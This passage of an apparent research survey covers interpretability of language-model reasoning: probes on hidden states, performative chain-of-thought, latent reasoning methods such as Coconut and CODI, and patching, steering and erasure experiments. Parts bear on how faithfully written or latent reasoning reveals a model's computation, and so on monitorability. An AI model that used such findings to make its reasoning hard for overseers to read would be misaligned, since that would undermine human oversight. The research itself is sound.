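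Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the model's final answer at least 90% probability at the first step and never dropped below that. These traces had fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and changes of course per step as the others, so such moments seem to reflect real uncertainty. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

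Position in the trace cannot explain these results, because it does not help predict which of four letters the model will choose. But the researchers told the monitor to answer "N/A" if the reasoning so far was not enough to predict the choice, so that it would not solve the question itself. This means the monitor is not a full text-only baseline. The gap shows that DeepSeek-R1 had not yet stated its answer, but the answer may still have been predictable from the text. On easy questions, a capable reader could often predict the model's choice from the question alone, because the model is usually right.

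### Correct answers from failed reasoning

Another way to find out what a hidden state contains is to let the model continue from it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set. As in Mehrafarin and Konstas's related study, they inserted hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a second run that asked for the answer without any steps. Each insertion replaced the state of the last prompt token at one layer, and the model then generated up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers.

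LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one replacement led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 that the model had got wrong with written reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states of failed reasoning often contain enough information to solve the problem.

However, the 99.5% is a best-of-many score. In a random sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 replacements succeeded, an average of 650 per problem, from an even larger number of attempts. When the original reasoning was wrong, the median share of successful replacements was 8.1%. A hundred independent attempts with an 8% chance each would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. The share of successes is more informative than the best result, and it was higher for correct traces than for incorrect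 ones in about 82% of pairs.

Many successful replacements also seem to have made the model reason again. The question was still in the second prompt, and a replaced state could lead the model to ignore the instruction not to show steps. When it wrote out full reasoning, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final number. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%). If the solution built up in the hidden states as the model wrote, later states should have worked more often.

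As a control, the researchers repeated the successful replacements with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still worked, so the content of the states matters. But this does not distinguish information about the particular problem from a general signal to write out steps. States taken from reasoning about a different problem would be a better control. Limiting outputs to fewer than 25 tokens, as the researchers did in some tests, separates these possibilities better than random vectors do, because it leaves little room for new reasoning. Under this limit, the model solved the most problems with states from the last quarter, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token position and layer.

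### When reasoning stops needing the picture

When a model reasons about a picture, experimenters can block its access to the picture and see whether the reasoning still works. In *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let the tokens a model generates attend to the picture's tokens only up to a chosen layer and only for a chosen number of generated tokens. The *visual access boundary* is the smallest amount of access that keeps accuracy within five percentage points of a target, such as the accuracy with full access. The main task was to count the objects in a drawing with a given colour, shape, location, angle or size.

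All six models, from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, had such a boundary, whether they answered directly or reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning made the output about 50 times longer but shifted the boundary by at most nine layers. In three larger models, the boundary for matching the accuracy of direct answers shifted by at most two layers. Osaka and colleagues infer that written reasoning mainly uses visual information already in the hidden states, without continually returning to the picture. A general caution about such experiments is that blocking a route can reveal what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does, as Salazar (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

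Written reasoning improved counting only for attributes the model could reliably name. When the researchers supplied the attributes as text, reasoning helped with all of them. In a separate test with one object per picture, linear probes could recover difficult attributes that the model struggled to state. These would count as cognitive failures in Theodoridis and colleagues' terms. Longer reasoning does little to fix them, because the model cannot count values it fails to put into words.

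Later experiments by Osaka and colleagues showed that when the model stops needing the picture depends partly on what it has already written. On one set of 50 counting problems, blocking the picture from the start of the written reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 24 to 28 points. In a task with a follow-up question, blocking it reduced accuracy before the model had written down the colours it needed, but had no visible effect afterwards. They also swapped in the model's internal states for a recoloured picture, which shifted its answers towards the count in the new picture only if it had not yet written the colours.

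To separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden states, the researchers then replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning under two conditions. In one, the question's tokens could attend to the picture, and in the other they could not. From token 65 onwards, the researchers blocked the picture in both. When the reasoning came from runs in which the question's tokens could attend to the picture, blocking lowered the score by 6 points if they could also attend to it in the replay and by 14 points if they could not. When the reasoning came from runs in which they could not, the drops were 16 and 36 points, respectively. The first 64 tokens were identical within each comparison, so the hidden states must have carried some information from the picture that the text did not.

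## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

In latent reasoning, a model writes no text before its answer, so a probe on one of its reasoning steps can't pick up a result the model has already written. This removes the main difficulty with probing written reasoning, though the probe may still find information that comes straight from the prompt.

### Feeding a hidden state back in

When a model writes, only the token it picks enters the first layer at the next position. As Kshirsagar explains in *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a method called Coconut skips the choice of a token and uses the hidden state itself as the next input:

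input at step k = final-layer hidden state at step k − 1

During latent steps, a result that first appears in a high layer can reach the lower layers of the next step without becoming a word. After a set number of these steps, a marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

### When the vector is the only carrier

In most designs, the fed-back vector is only one of several sources of information for later steps. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes latent steps that can depend on the image, the question and all earlier latent steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) defines the answer as depending on both the prompt and the latent vectors. If an agent's position were missing from the third vector, the model could still get it from the prompt when computing the fourth.

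Information lost at one step is guaranteed to be missing from all later steps only if each step receives nothing but the previous vector, which is the condition for the data processing inequality. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to meeting this condition than most methods. In its first training stage, neither the question nor the answer can attend to the image, so visual information reaches the answer only through the latent tokens. If a visual detail is missing from all of them, the answer can't depend on it. But each latent token can attend to the image, so a detail missing from one may be present in the next. In the second training stage, the answer can attend to the image again.

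*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) also forces predictions to pass through latent states, but those states repeatedly draw information from the image. In all these designs, a fact could disappear from one latent step and return at a later one.

### What probes find in CODI

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies CODI, a method that trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning steps, while the student has to produce the same answer using six latent vectors instead. Training also pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

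The main experiments use a three-layer transformer and an arithmetic task in which each state depends on the one before:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, and "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the second state, s₂, is 55 mod 50, or 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This is a two-hop problem because it takes two updates, and s₂ is the only intermediate state.

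Linear probes could read s₂ after the second layer at the marker that begins the latent phase. They could still read it at all six latent steps, with accuracy near 100% (chance was 2%). Probes could read the last input, x₃, at its own token in the prompt, but they mostly failed at the six latent steps. They succeeded again at the marker that ends the latent phase (near 100%) and at the marker just before the answer (about 85%).

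In CODI, x₃ can return after being truly lost from the latent vectors because several attention heads at the answer marker attend directly to x₃ in the prompt. It could not return if the latent vectors were the only carrier. The final answer depends on both s₂ and x₃, which the study concludes the model combines only at the answer marker. Activation patching supports this, since restoring the latent steps did nothing to repair a run with the wrong x₃. The latent steps seem to prepare the current state rather than the answer.

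Even for s₂, a high probe score did not mean that the model relied on that step. The researchers replaced single latent states with states from another problem that had the same x₃ but a different s₂. Replacing the first latent state switched the model's answer to the other problem's in 80.1% of cases. Replacing the fifth did so in 0.5% of cases, and replacing the sixth never did, although probes could read s₂ there too.

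#### More hops

On three-hop problems, both intermediate states became readable in most of the trained models. The first appeared early in the latent phase, and the second was clearest at the marker that ends it. In some models, only the second was readable.

In problems with four or more hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. In a five-hop problem, for example, s₄ appeared in the early latent steps and s₅ towards the end, while s₂ and s₃ appeared at neither the latent steps nor the input tokens. The same pattern held for 31 hops. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps, or up to seven layers, did not produce a longer chain of states.

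The plots for these longer problems come from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to hidden states at earlier layers and needs no training. According to the study, linear probes give matching results. Neither method would detect a state that the model encodes nonlinearly.

The arithmetic helps explain why the model can skip them. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 leaves only five possible results, so ten different states lead to each one. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge states in this way. After a few such updates, the early states have little or no influence on the answer. This information loss is part of the problem itself, so a model that follows only the last few updates can often be right.

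With a prime modulus, no input merges any states. On sequences of up to 32 inputs, CODI's accuracy was 8.7% with modulus 41 and 44.0% with modulus 50, while a model trained to write its steps scored 100% on both. With modulus 41, the last intermediate state was also no longer readable in CODI's latent steps. This is better evidence that CODI failed to compute the state than that it computed the state and lost it. Modulus 46 is an intermediate case because it is not prime, but nearly all the inputs that merge states erase only whether the state was odd or even. CODI's accuracy with modulus 46 was only 16.7%.

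The probes used only runs with correct answers, so their results may make early states seem readable less often than they are. On long problems, a model that tracks only the last updates will be right mostly when the early states don't matter, so keeping only correct runs selects for those cases.

### Matching latent vectors to written steps

The correct intermediate states are harder to define for ordinary mathematics problems, so *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares latent vectors with a written solution to the same problem. It averages the latent vectors assigned to each written step and compares the average with the hidden state at the end of that step.

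They compared the latent averages with the written steps in three ways. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether problems that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in the other, and they report a strong match. They then trained a linear map to turn each latent average into the hidden state of the written step. The map raised the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, by 0.61 compared with using no map. When they passed the latent averages through the model's output layer, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

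Chang and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors are compressed but faithful versions of the written steps. Of the three measures, the linear map is closest to a linear probe, but it predicts a whole vector instead of a chosen fact. If the hidden states of all written steps share a large common component, a map could score well by predicting little more than their average. CKA subtracts the averages, but both sets of vectors come from the same problems, so similar wording could produce some of the match. A stricter test would check whether the map's prediction matches the step from its own problem more closely than the same step from other problems.

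The model also rarely needed the vectors. When the researchers removed all of them, only 10.7% of answers changed. Kshirsagar found something similar in a chess model, where the answer depends on where the pieces are. Replacing every latent vector with one fixed vector, or with noise of the same size, did not detectably change how often the model made legal moves. Setting them to zero cut that rate from 61% to 9%. Since the fixed vector contained no more information about the board than the zeros did, the drop probably came from giving the model an input unlike any it was trained on.

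### Can latent vectors keep what words lose?

Researchers proposed latent visual reasoning partly to preserve spatial detail. A phrase such as "to the left of the lamp" omits most of a scene's layout, which a vector might keep. Models that reason this way produce a start marker, a few latent vectors called slots, an end marker and then the answer. Developers often train the slots to resemble an image encoder's output for a helpful picture, such as a close-up of the relevant region. To test whether this works, researchers have mostly used similarity measures, question answering and interventions instead of linear probes.

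#### Nearly identical vectors

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the latent vectors of three such models across different inputs. Vectors at the same position were very similar even when the images and tasks differed, and they became more alike with each step.

They then wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about new attributes of image regions that one of the models, Monet, had already reasoned about. When Monet received only its earlier latent vectors, it did worse than a baseline that guessed from the question text. With the image, it answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly (76.67%).

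Li and colleagues call this a probing analysis, but it tests whether the model can answer questions from the vectors, not whether a trained classifier can extract information from them. Monet normally receives the image along with the vectors, so it may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar.

High similarity does not rule out readable information either. Suppose every vector consists of the same shared part plus an individual part that is one-fifth as long and points in an unrelated direction. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of

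1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

A linear probe can ignore the part that the vectors share, and it might read a fact perfectly from the part specific to each one. Training linear probes to predict an object's position from these vectors would test this directly.

#### Slots and markers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, tested six versions of three methods on four visual benchmarks. They designed one of the methods, MVH, to give the slots as much useful visual content as possible. Its slots were less alike across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for the other two methods, ILVR and Monet.

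The contents of the slots still had little effect on accuracy. Replacing them with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 0.027. For one version of MVH, inserting slots saved from runs with the image into runs without it raised accuracy from 0.228 to 0.276, compared with 0.845 when the image was available. The slots recovered only 7.8% of the accuracy lost without the image, though this estimate is based on few examples.

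Guo and colleagues also inserted slots from one example into another. The model switched to the first example's answer 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, which they compare with a chance rate of 25%. That comparison is not very informative, because a model that ignores its slots will mostly keep its original answer and so fall well below 25%. A better baseline would be how often the model gives the first example's answer when no slots are exchanged.

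They then took the questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. Keeping just the start and end markers preserved 78% to 100% of these correct answers in most versions of MVH and ILVR. In some versions, zeroing the markers instead made accuracy collapse and caused the model to produce latent blocks endlessly. The markers seem to act as a learned signal that changes how the model processes the question. In MVH and ILVR, the model also focused on a narrower part of the image at the slots than when writing its answer.

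These models could see the image throughout. Guo and colleagues note that designs with restricted access to the image might use their slots differently.

#### When the image is not enough

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested that possibility by changing the training data. They suspected that models ignore their latent vectors because a close-up of part of an image adds nothing the model can't already see. They trained one method, LanteRn, on three kinds of data. The first used ordinary close-ups. The second also masked the relevant region in the main image, so only the latent vectors contained it. In the third, the model saw a shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to a new shape, choosing among four options. For this task, the latent vectors encoded a picture of the rotation.

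The table gives accuracy in per cent when the researchers supplied the correct latent vectors or replaced them:

| Latent vectors | Close-up | Close-up, region masked | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated picture | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| None, model trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

The model relied on the vectors when they supplied information it could not easily get from the image, but it could not produce good ones itself. With the latent vectors it generated, its accuracy on the rotations was 33%, about the same as that of the model trained with placeholders. The generated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 across examples.

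*Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) explains why ordinary training does not correct this. The training objective checks the text of the answer but not the route by which the model reached it. Once the model ignores the latent vectors, they also receive little training signal. The study describes the collapse as

I(y; z | q, v, t) ≈ 0

where y is the answer, z the latent vectors, q the question, v the image and t the text so far. Read as ordinary mutual information, this would hold for any latent vectors that the model computes from q, v and t without randomness, however helpful they were, so usable information is the better measure here.

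### Training schemes that report better latents

Several later methods try to make the latent vectors both informative and necessary. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains individual latent vectors to predict the bounding box and a description of a relevant image region. Late in training, it also blocks the answer from attending to the image and the question, with a probability that rises from 30% to 100%.

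Their model scored 83.8% on V*, a test of finding small details in images, compared with 81.9% for Monet and 76.7% for the model they started from. Its latent vectors were much less alike across images than those of earlier methods. Training the model without the attention block lowered accuracy more than any other change did, and made the vectors similar again.

The bounding-box predictor starts out much like a probe, because Cui and colleagues first train it on hidden states from a frozen model. They then train the model to make the predictor more accurate. Accurate boxes therefore show that latent vectors can hold a location when the model is trained to store it, but not that they would otherwise. The finished model can also attend to the image again when it answers, so it may not rely on the stored location. MVH is a reason for caution, since its slots were relatively diverse but their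 contents hardly affected accuracy.

*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) reports, based on heatmaps and cosine similarities, that latent vectors respond to the image regions relevant to each question. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* provides more direct evidence from interventions, which indicate that predictions depend on what the latent states contain about the image, even when the question stays the same.

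## Interventions: does the model use what the probe can read?

A probe can read a fact perfectly from a hidden state even if the model reads a different copy of it, or none. Suppose the fact is a number y that is +1 or −1, and the hidden state consists of two numbers that both equal y. A probe that puts all its weight on the first number scores 100% whether the model's later layers read the first number, the second or neither, so we can't use its score to distinguish these cases.

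Changing the state is a better test, but the two copies can make its results misleading too. If researchers set the first number to zero, the probe fails. If the model reads the second number, it will answer as before, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that it does not use the fact. If it reads the first, it will start making mistakes, although the state still contains the fact. Jiang uses this example to explain why a common test of whether a model uses a fact is unreliable.

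### Patching, steering and erasure

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save a hidden state, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", something in the copied state affects which city it names. This information may not be what a probe reads, because a full hidden state contains much else. If the model still continues with "Rome", it may be getting the landmark from tokens or layers that the patch did not change.

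A narrower patch copies only the part of the state along a chosen direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·h_A − v·h)v

Here h_A is the state from the other run. The intervention changes the state only along v, so we can learn more from a success about which part of the state matters.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding a "left" direction makes the model answer "left", the model responds to that direction, though it may not rely on it in normal use. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change an answer, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length. If steering fails, the model may not use the fact, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction, strength, token or layer.

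Erasure deletes one or more directions from the model's hidden state h. For a single direction w of length 1, usually taken from a probe's weights, the edited state is h′ = h − (w·h)w. If this lowers the model's performance more than deleting random directions does, the model needed something in the deleted part. If performance doesn't drop, the model may not need the fact at that site, provided that the erasure fully removed the fact.

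### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs the grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict a property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left. It stops when a new classifier is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

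They applied this to BERT's last hidden states and measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word. The input included the word in this version of the test, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
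| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on part-of-speech information, since erasing it harmed them far more than deleting the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because the method deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much harm. For phrase boundaries, probes were 83% to 85% accurate, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

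Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing that property hurt the model's performance. But they tested only six properties and deleted a different number of directions for each. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a readable property may be unnecessary at the point where the probe reads it.

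Erasing a property may also remove information correlated with it. To test for this, the researchers added the true labels back as extra features and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

The results changed somewhat when Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Before any deletions, accuracy was about 58%. Erasing the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly. These tests altered the last hidden state, so they cannot rule out that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The researchers suggest such earlier use as an explanation for the first result.

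### Deleting one direction does not remove a fact

Many studies delete only the direction their probe uses and do not repeat the process. Jiang tested what this removes from small transformers, recurrent networks and models of the Mamba family, which update a running state as they read. The models had to track the nesting depth of brackets, whether the number of ones so far in a string of ones and zeros was odd or even (parity), or the combined result of a series of permutations.

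Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the model's states and trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe came within about two points of the original score. For a transformer tracking bracket depth, accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion. For Mamba on parity, it was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. Deleting every direction used by a probe with several outputs did not remove the information either.

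Deleting the direction reduced the models' own accuracy by about a third on bracket depth, but by less than 5% on parity and permutations. (An appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models and does not explain the discrepancy.) The size of the drop does not show whether the model needed the fact, because deleting the direction did not remove the fact.

One reason is that the direction that reads a fact best usually differs from the direction in which the fact shifts the state. Suppose a state contains two noisy copies, y + e₁ and y + e₂, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The best linear probe relies more on the cleaner copy, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Deleting that direction leaves one combination, the first copy minus four times the second:

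(y + e₁) − 4(y + e₂) = −3y + (e₁ − 4e₂)

The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a new probe can still read y correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

#### Erasing until probes fail

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection and compared it with deleting a random subspace of the same size. The damage is

relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

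A drop of 1 means the model performs at chance. On parity and permutations, the small models had drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of architecture and task. Random deletions caused drops of at most 0.04.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of their 768 directions:

| Model and task | Drop after erasure | Drop after random deletion | New probe after erasure | Chance |
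|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.71 | 0.02 | 53.8% | 50% |
| Mamba, parity | 0.89 | 0.01 | 63.5% | 50% |
| Pythia, bracket depth | 0.92 | 0.42 | 42.0% | 9.1% |
| Mamba, bracket depth | 0.71 | 0.10 | 49.2% | 9.1% |

On parity, the fuller test reversed the conclusion suggested by deleting a single direction. That deletion had lowered Pythia's performance by at most 3.6% and Mamba's by almost nothing, which would have implied that neither model depended on what the probe read. The deletion barely changed Mamba's state because the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one.

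The erasure was still incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs brought a new probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds. The drops also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Deleting random directions is also a lenient comparison. Probe directions often carried tens of times as much variance as random ones, so deleting many of them may remove other information that the model needs. Jiang matched the variance when testing single directions, but matched only the number of dimensions for larger subspaces. Elazar and colleagues address this problem more directly with their test of giving the labels back.

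After 23 deletions in one of the small Mamba models, a new probe for parity was 51.4% accurate, about chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. Jiang made the deletions in the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation and the output weights. The right answers can only have come from the altered states, so those states must still have contained the parity in a form that the probe missed.

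#### Readable layers and fragile layers

The layer where a fact is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where an edit does the most damage. Jiang deleted the probe's direction at each layer in turn, for bracket depth:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
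| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

On parity and permutations, Pythia-160M's two peaks fell at the same layer, and no layer of Mamba showed an effect clearly different from that of random deletions. The sweep also deleted only a single direction, which Jiang had shown does not remove the fact. It therefore measures how sensitive each layer is to a change in one direction. The layer where full erasure would do the most damage is still unknown.

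Jiang also patched Mamba's hidden state at layer 22, the second to last, by copying in the state at the answer position from a run with a different correct answer. This closed 97.5% of the gap between the two runs' scores for that answer on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. The state at that layer nearly determines the answer, even though deleting any one direction from it has little effect.

Researchers also have to edit the same quantity they probed. Mamba's code returns a layer's output and the residual stream before that layer as separate values, and their sum is the hidden state. For Pythia, a widely used library returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation, while an edit usually changes it before that step. Researchers who probe one quantity and edit another may find no effect simply because of the mismatch.

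### An edit that succeeds for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an edit changes the answer as predicted even though the model does not normally use the edited direction. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0, although later layers would produce the answer "left" if it were 1.

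Now patch from a "left" run, (1, 0), into a "right" run, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The runs differ along the diagonal only because of the first number, but the patch changes both:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "left". The correlation with the fact came from the first number, but the effect on the answer came from the second, through a pathway that is normally dormant. Copying the whole state would reveal the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) would leave the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged.

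Such directions are a particular risk when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most effectively. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 Small must work out which of two names completes a sentence. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions in the sentence, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are prone to the illusion because their output weights map many of the directions inside them to zero, so plenty of directions correlate with a fact but have no effect on the layer's output.

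Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the model really stores the fact in both directions and that their effects normally cancel, because this would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a fact. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. They found a direction there for the same information about names, and further experiments confirmed its role in the model's computation.

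The illusion also affects fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. A small change to one layer can create a working pathway even if that layer never stored the fact. This may explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed whether or not the fact seems to be stored in the edited layer.

### Editing the grid-world agent

Arghal and colleagues patched whole hidden states of their grid-world agent. They paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, keeping only pairs that had no optimal move in common and where the agent had chosen an optimal move in both grids. They then copied states from one run to the other at four sites: all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, and the two sets of formatting tokens they had also probed, one before the reasoning and one after it.

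Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the predicted move in 456 runs. According to the paper's appendix, patching all layers at once always changed it. According to the main text, however, all-layer patching worked only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. The predicted move did not change in 144 control runs in which the best move should have stayed the same.

The success of all-layer patching is unsurprising. If every hidden state at the grid's tokens comes from the other run, later tokens attend to the other grid, much as if the researchers had edited the prompt. At the token just before the move, an all-layer patch replaces the final hidden state, from which the model computes the move. These results confirm that the move depends on the grid but provide little evidence about how the model encodes the grid.

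The single-layer failures (0 out of 456) are also weaker evidence than they appear. Patching the grid's tokens at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still read the original grid from those layers. If the 24 layers are numbered from zero, layer 23 is the last, and no later token can read a patch made there. Such a patch could only work at the token that produces the move, which was not among the four sites.

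#### Text edits against activation edits

Okcu and colleagues compared edits to the agent's written reasoning with edits to its hidden states. In one experiment, they took two decisions in which the agent had chosen different moves, combined the prompt from one with the beginning of the reasoning from the other, and forced an immediate answer. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

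The researchers could often change the model's move by adding one sentence that named its second choice as the correct move. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the named move. At 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Because the added sentence states the answer, the model may simply have repeated it. The experiment shows that the text influences the move, but not that the model normally works out its move from what it has written about the maze.

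The activation edits were applied to the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer, or fewer in short traces. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Copying a small subspace from a run with a different preferred move never produced that run's move. Copying the entire window at one layer produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested, and changed the move in some way in 25.0%.

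Okcu and colleagues stress that these failures do not show that the model ignores the information at this site. They had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they could not check whether their method could change its moves. They chose the site because a nonlinear probe there could predict how decisive the model was, meaning how strongly it favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for trace length alone. But their edits tried to change which move the model chose. To test whether the model uses the decoded information, one would have to edit the information about decisiveness and see whether the move probabilities became more or less even.

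Neither study edited the agent's position along the directions its position probes used, so there is still no direct test of whether the model uses the decoded position.

### Moving objects to the left or right

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, report edits that did change spatial answers. They first used patching to locate the spatial information. They gave vision-language models a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, and copied some of one layer's hidden states from the mirrored run into the original run. Copying the states of the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and copying those of the text tokens changed it in later ones. Copying only the states of the words for the objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers,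 which suggests that spatial information moves from the image to these words.

The researchers repeated the swaps with recoloured pictures as a control, but the results were mostly noise. Their measure divides the effect of the swap by the effect of changing the picture. Recolouring probably has little effect on an answer about left and right, and dividing by a number close to zero gives erratic results.

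To extract the spatial information, they placed objects in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid in artificial pictures and recorded the hidden state at each object's name. They then computed

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [h(object at i, j) − average of h(object) over all cells]

The subtraction removes what the state encodes about the object itself and leaves what depends on its position. Kang and colleagues call the resulting vector a spatial ID. In many models, the 16 vectors form a rough grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical axis.

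Next, they steered the models' answers about real photographs. At the word for one object, they added the spatial ID for one position and subtracted the ID for its mirror image. Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this reversed which of the two opposite answers was more likely in a median of 64.6% of cases (64.4% in a figure caption). Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%.

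Random vectors probably had such a large effect because the edits were strong. The researchers made each vector five times as long as the hidden state it changed. The comparison also favours the spatial IDs somewhat, because the researchers chose the three layers where the IDs worked best and tested random vectors at those same layers.

Other tests suggest that the effect is specific to spatial information. In LLaVA, horizontal spatial IDs changed answers about left and right but not about above and below, and vertical IDs did the reverse. Depth was less cleanly separated, since moving an object up or down in LLaVA also changed whether the model described it as in front or behind. In Qwen-7B, adding the IDs at object words reversed 72.4% of answers, compared with 48.0% when they were added at the words "left" and "right".

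Kang and colleagues also repaired some errors. When LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision gave wrong answers, the spatial IDs at the object words tended to be wrong too, whereas the true relation stayed readable in the errors that Ma and colleagues selected. In artificial pictures, inserting the correct IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4%, and inserting them at middle layers raised Llama's by about 1%.

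A dormant pathway is a less likely explanation here than in Makelov and colleagues' example. The spatial IDs come from averages over hidden states from real inputs, so a direction that never varies across those inputs would contribute nothing to them. Kang and colleagues also did not choose the vectors for their effect on the output. But vectors this long may push the model into states that no picture would produce, so the 64.6% measures how much the IDs can control the answer, which may be more than they do in normal use.

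### Why a failed edit does not show disuse

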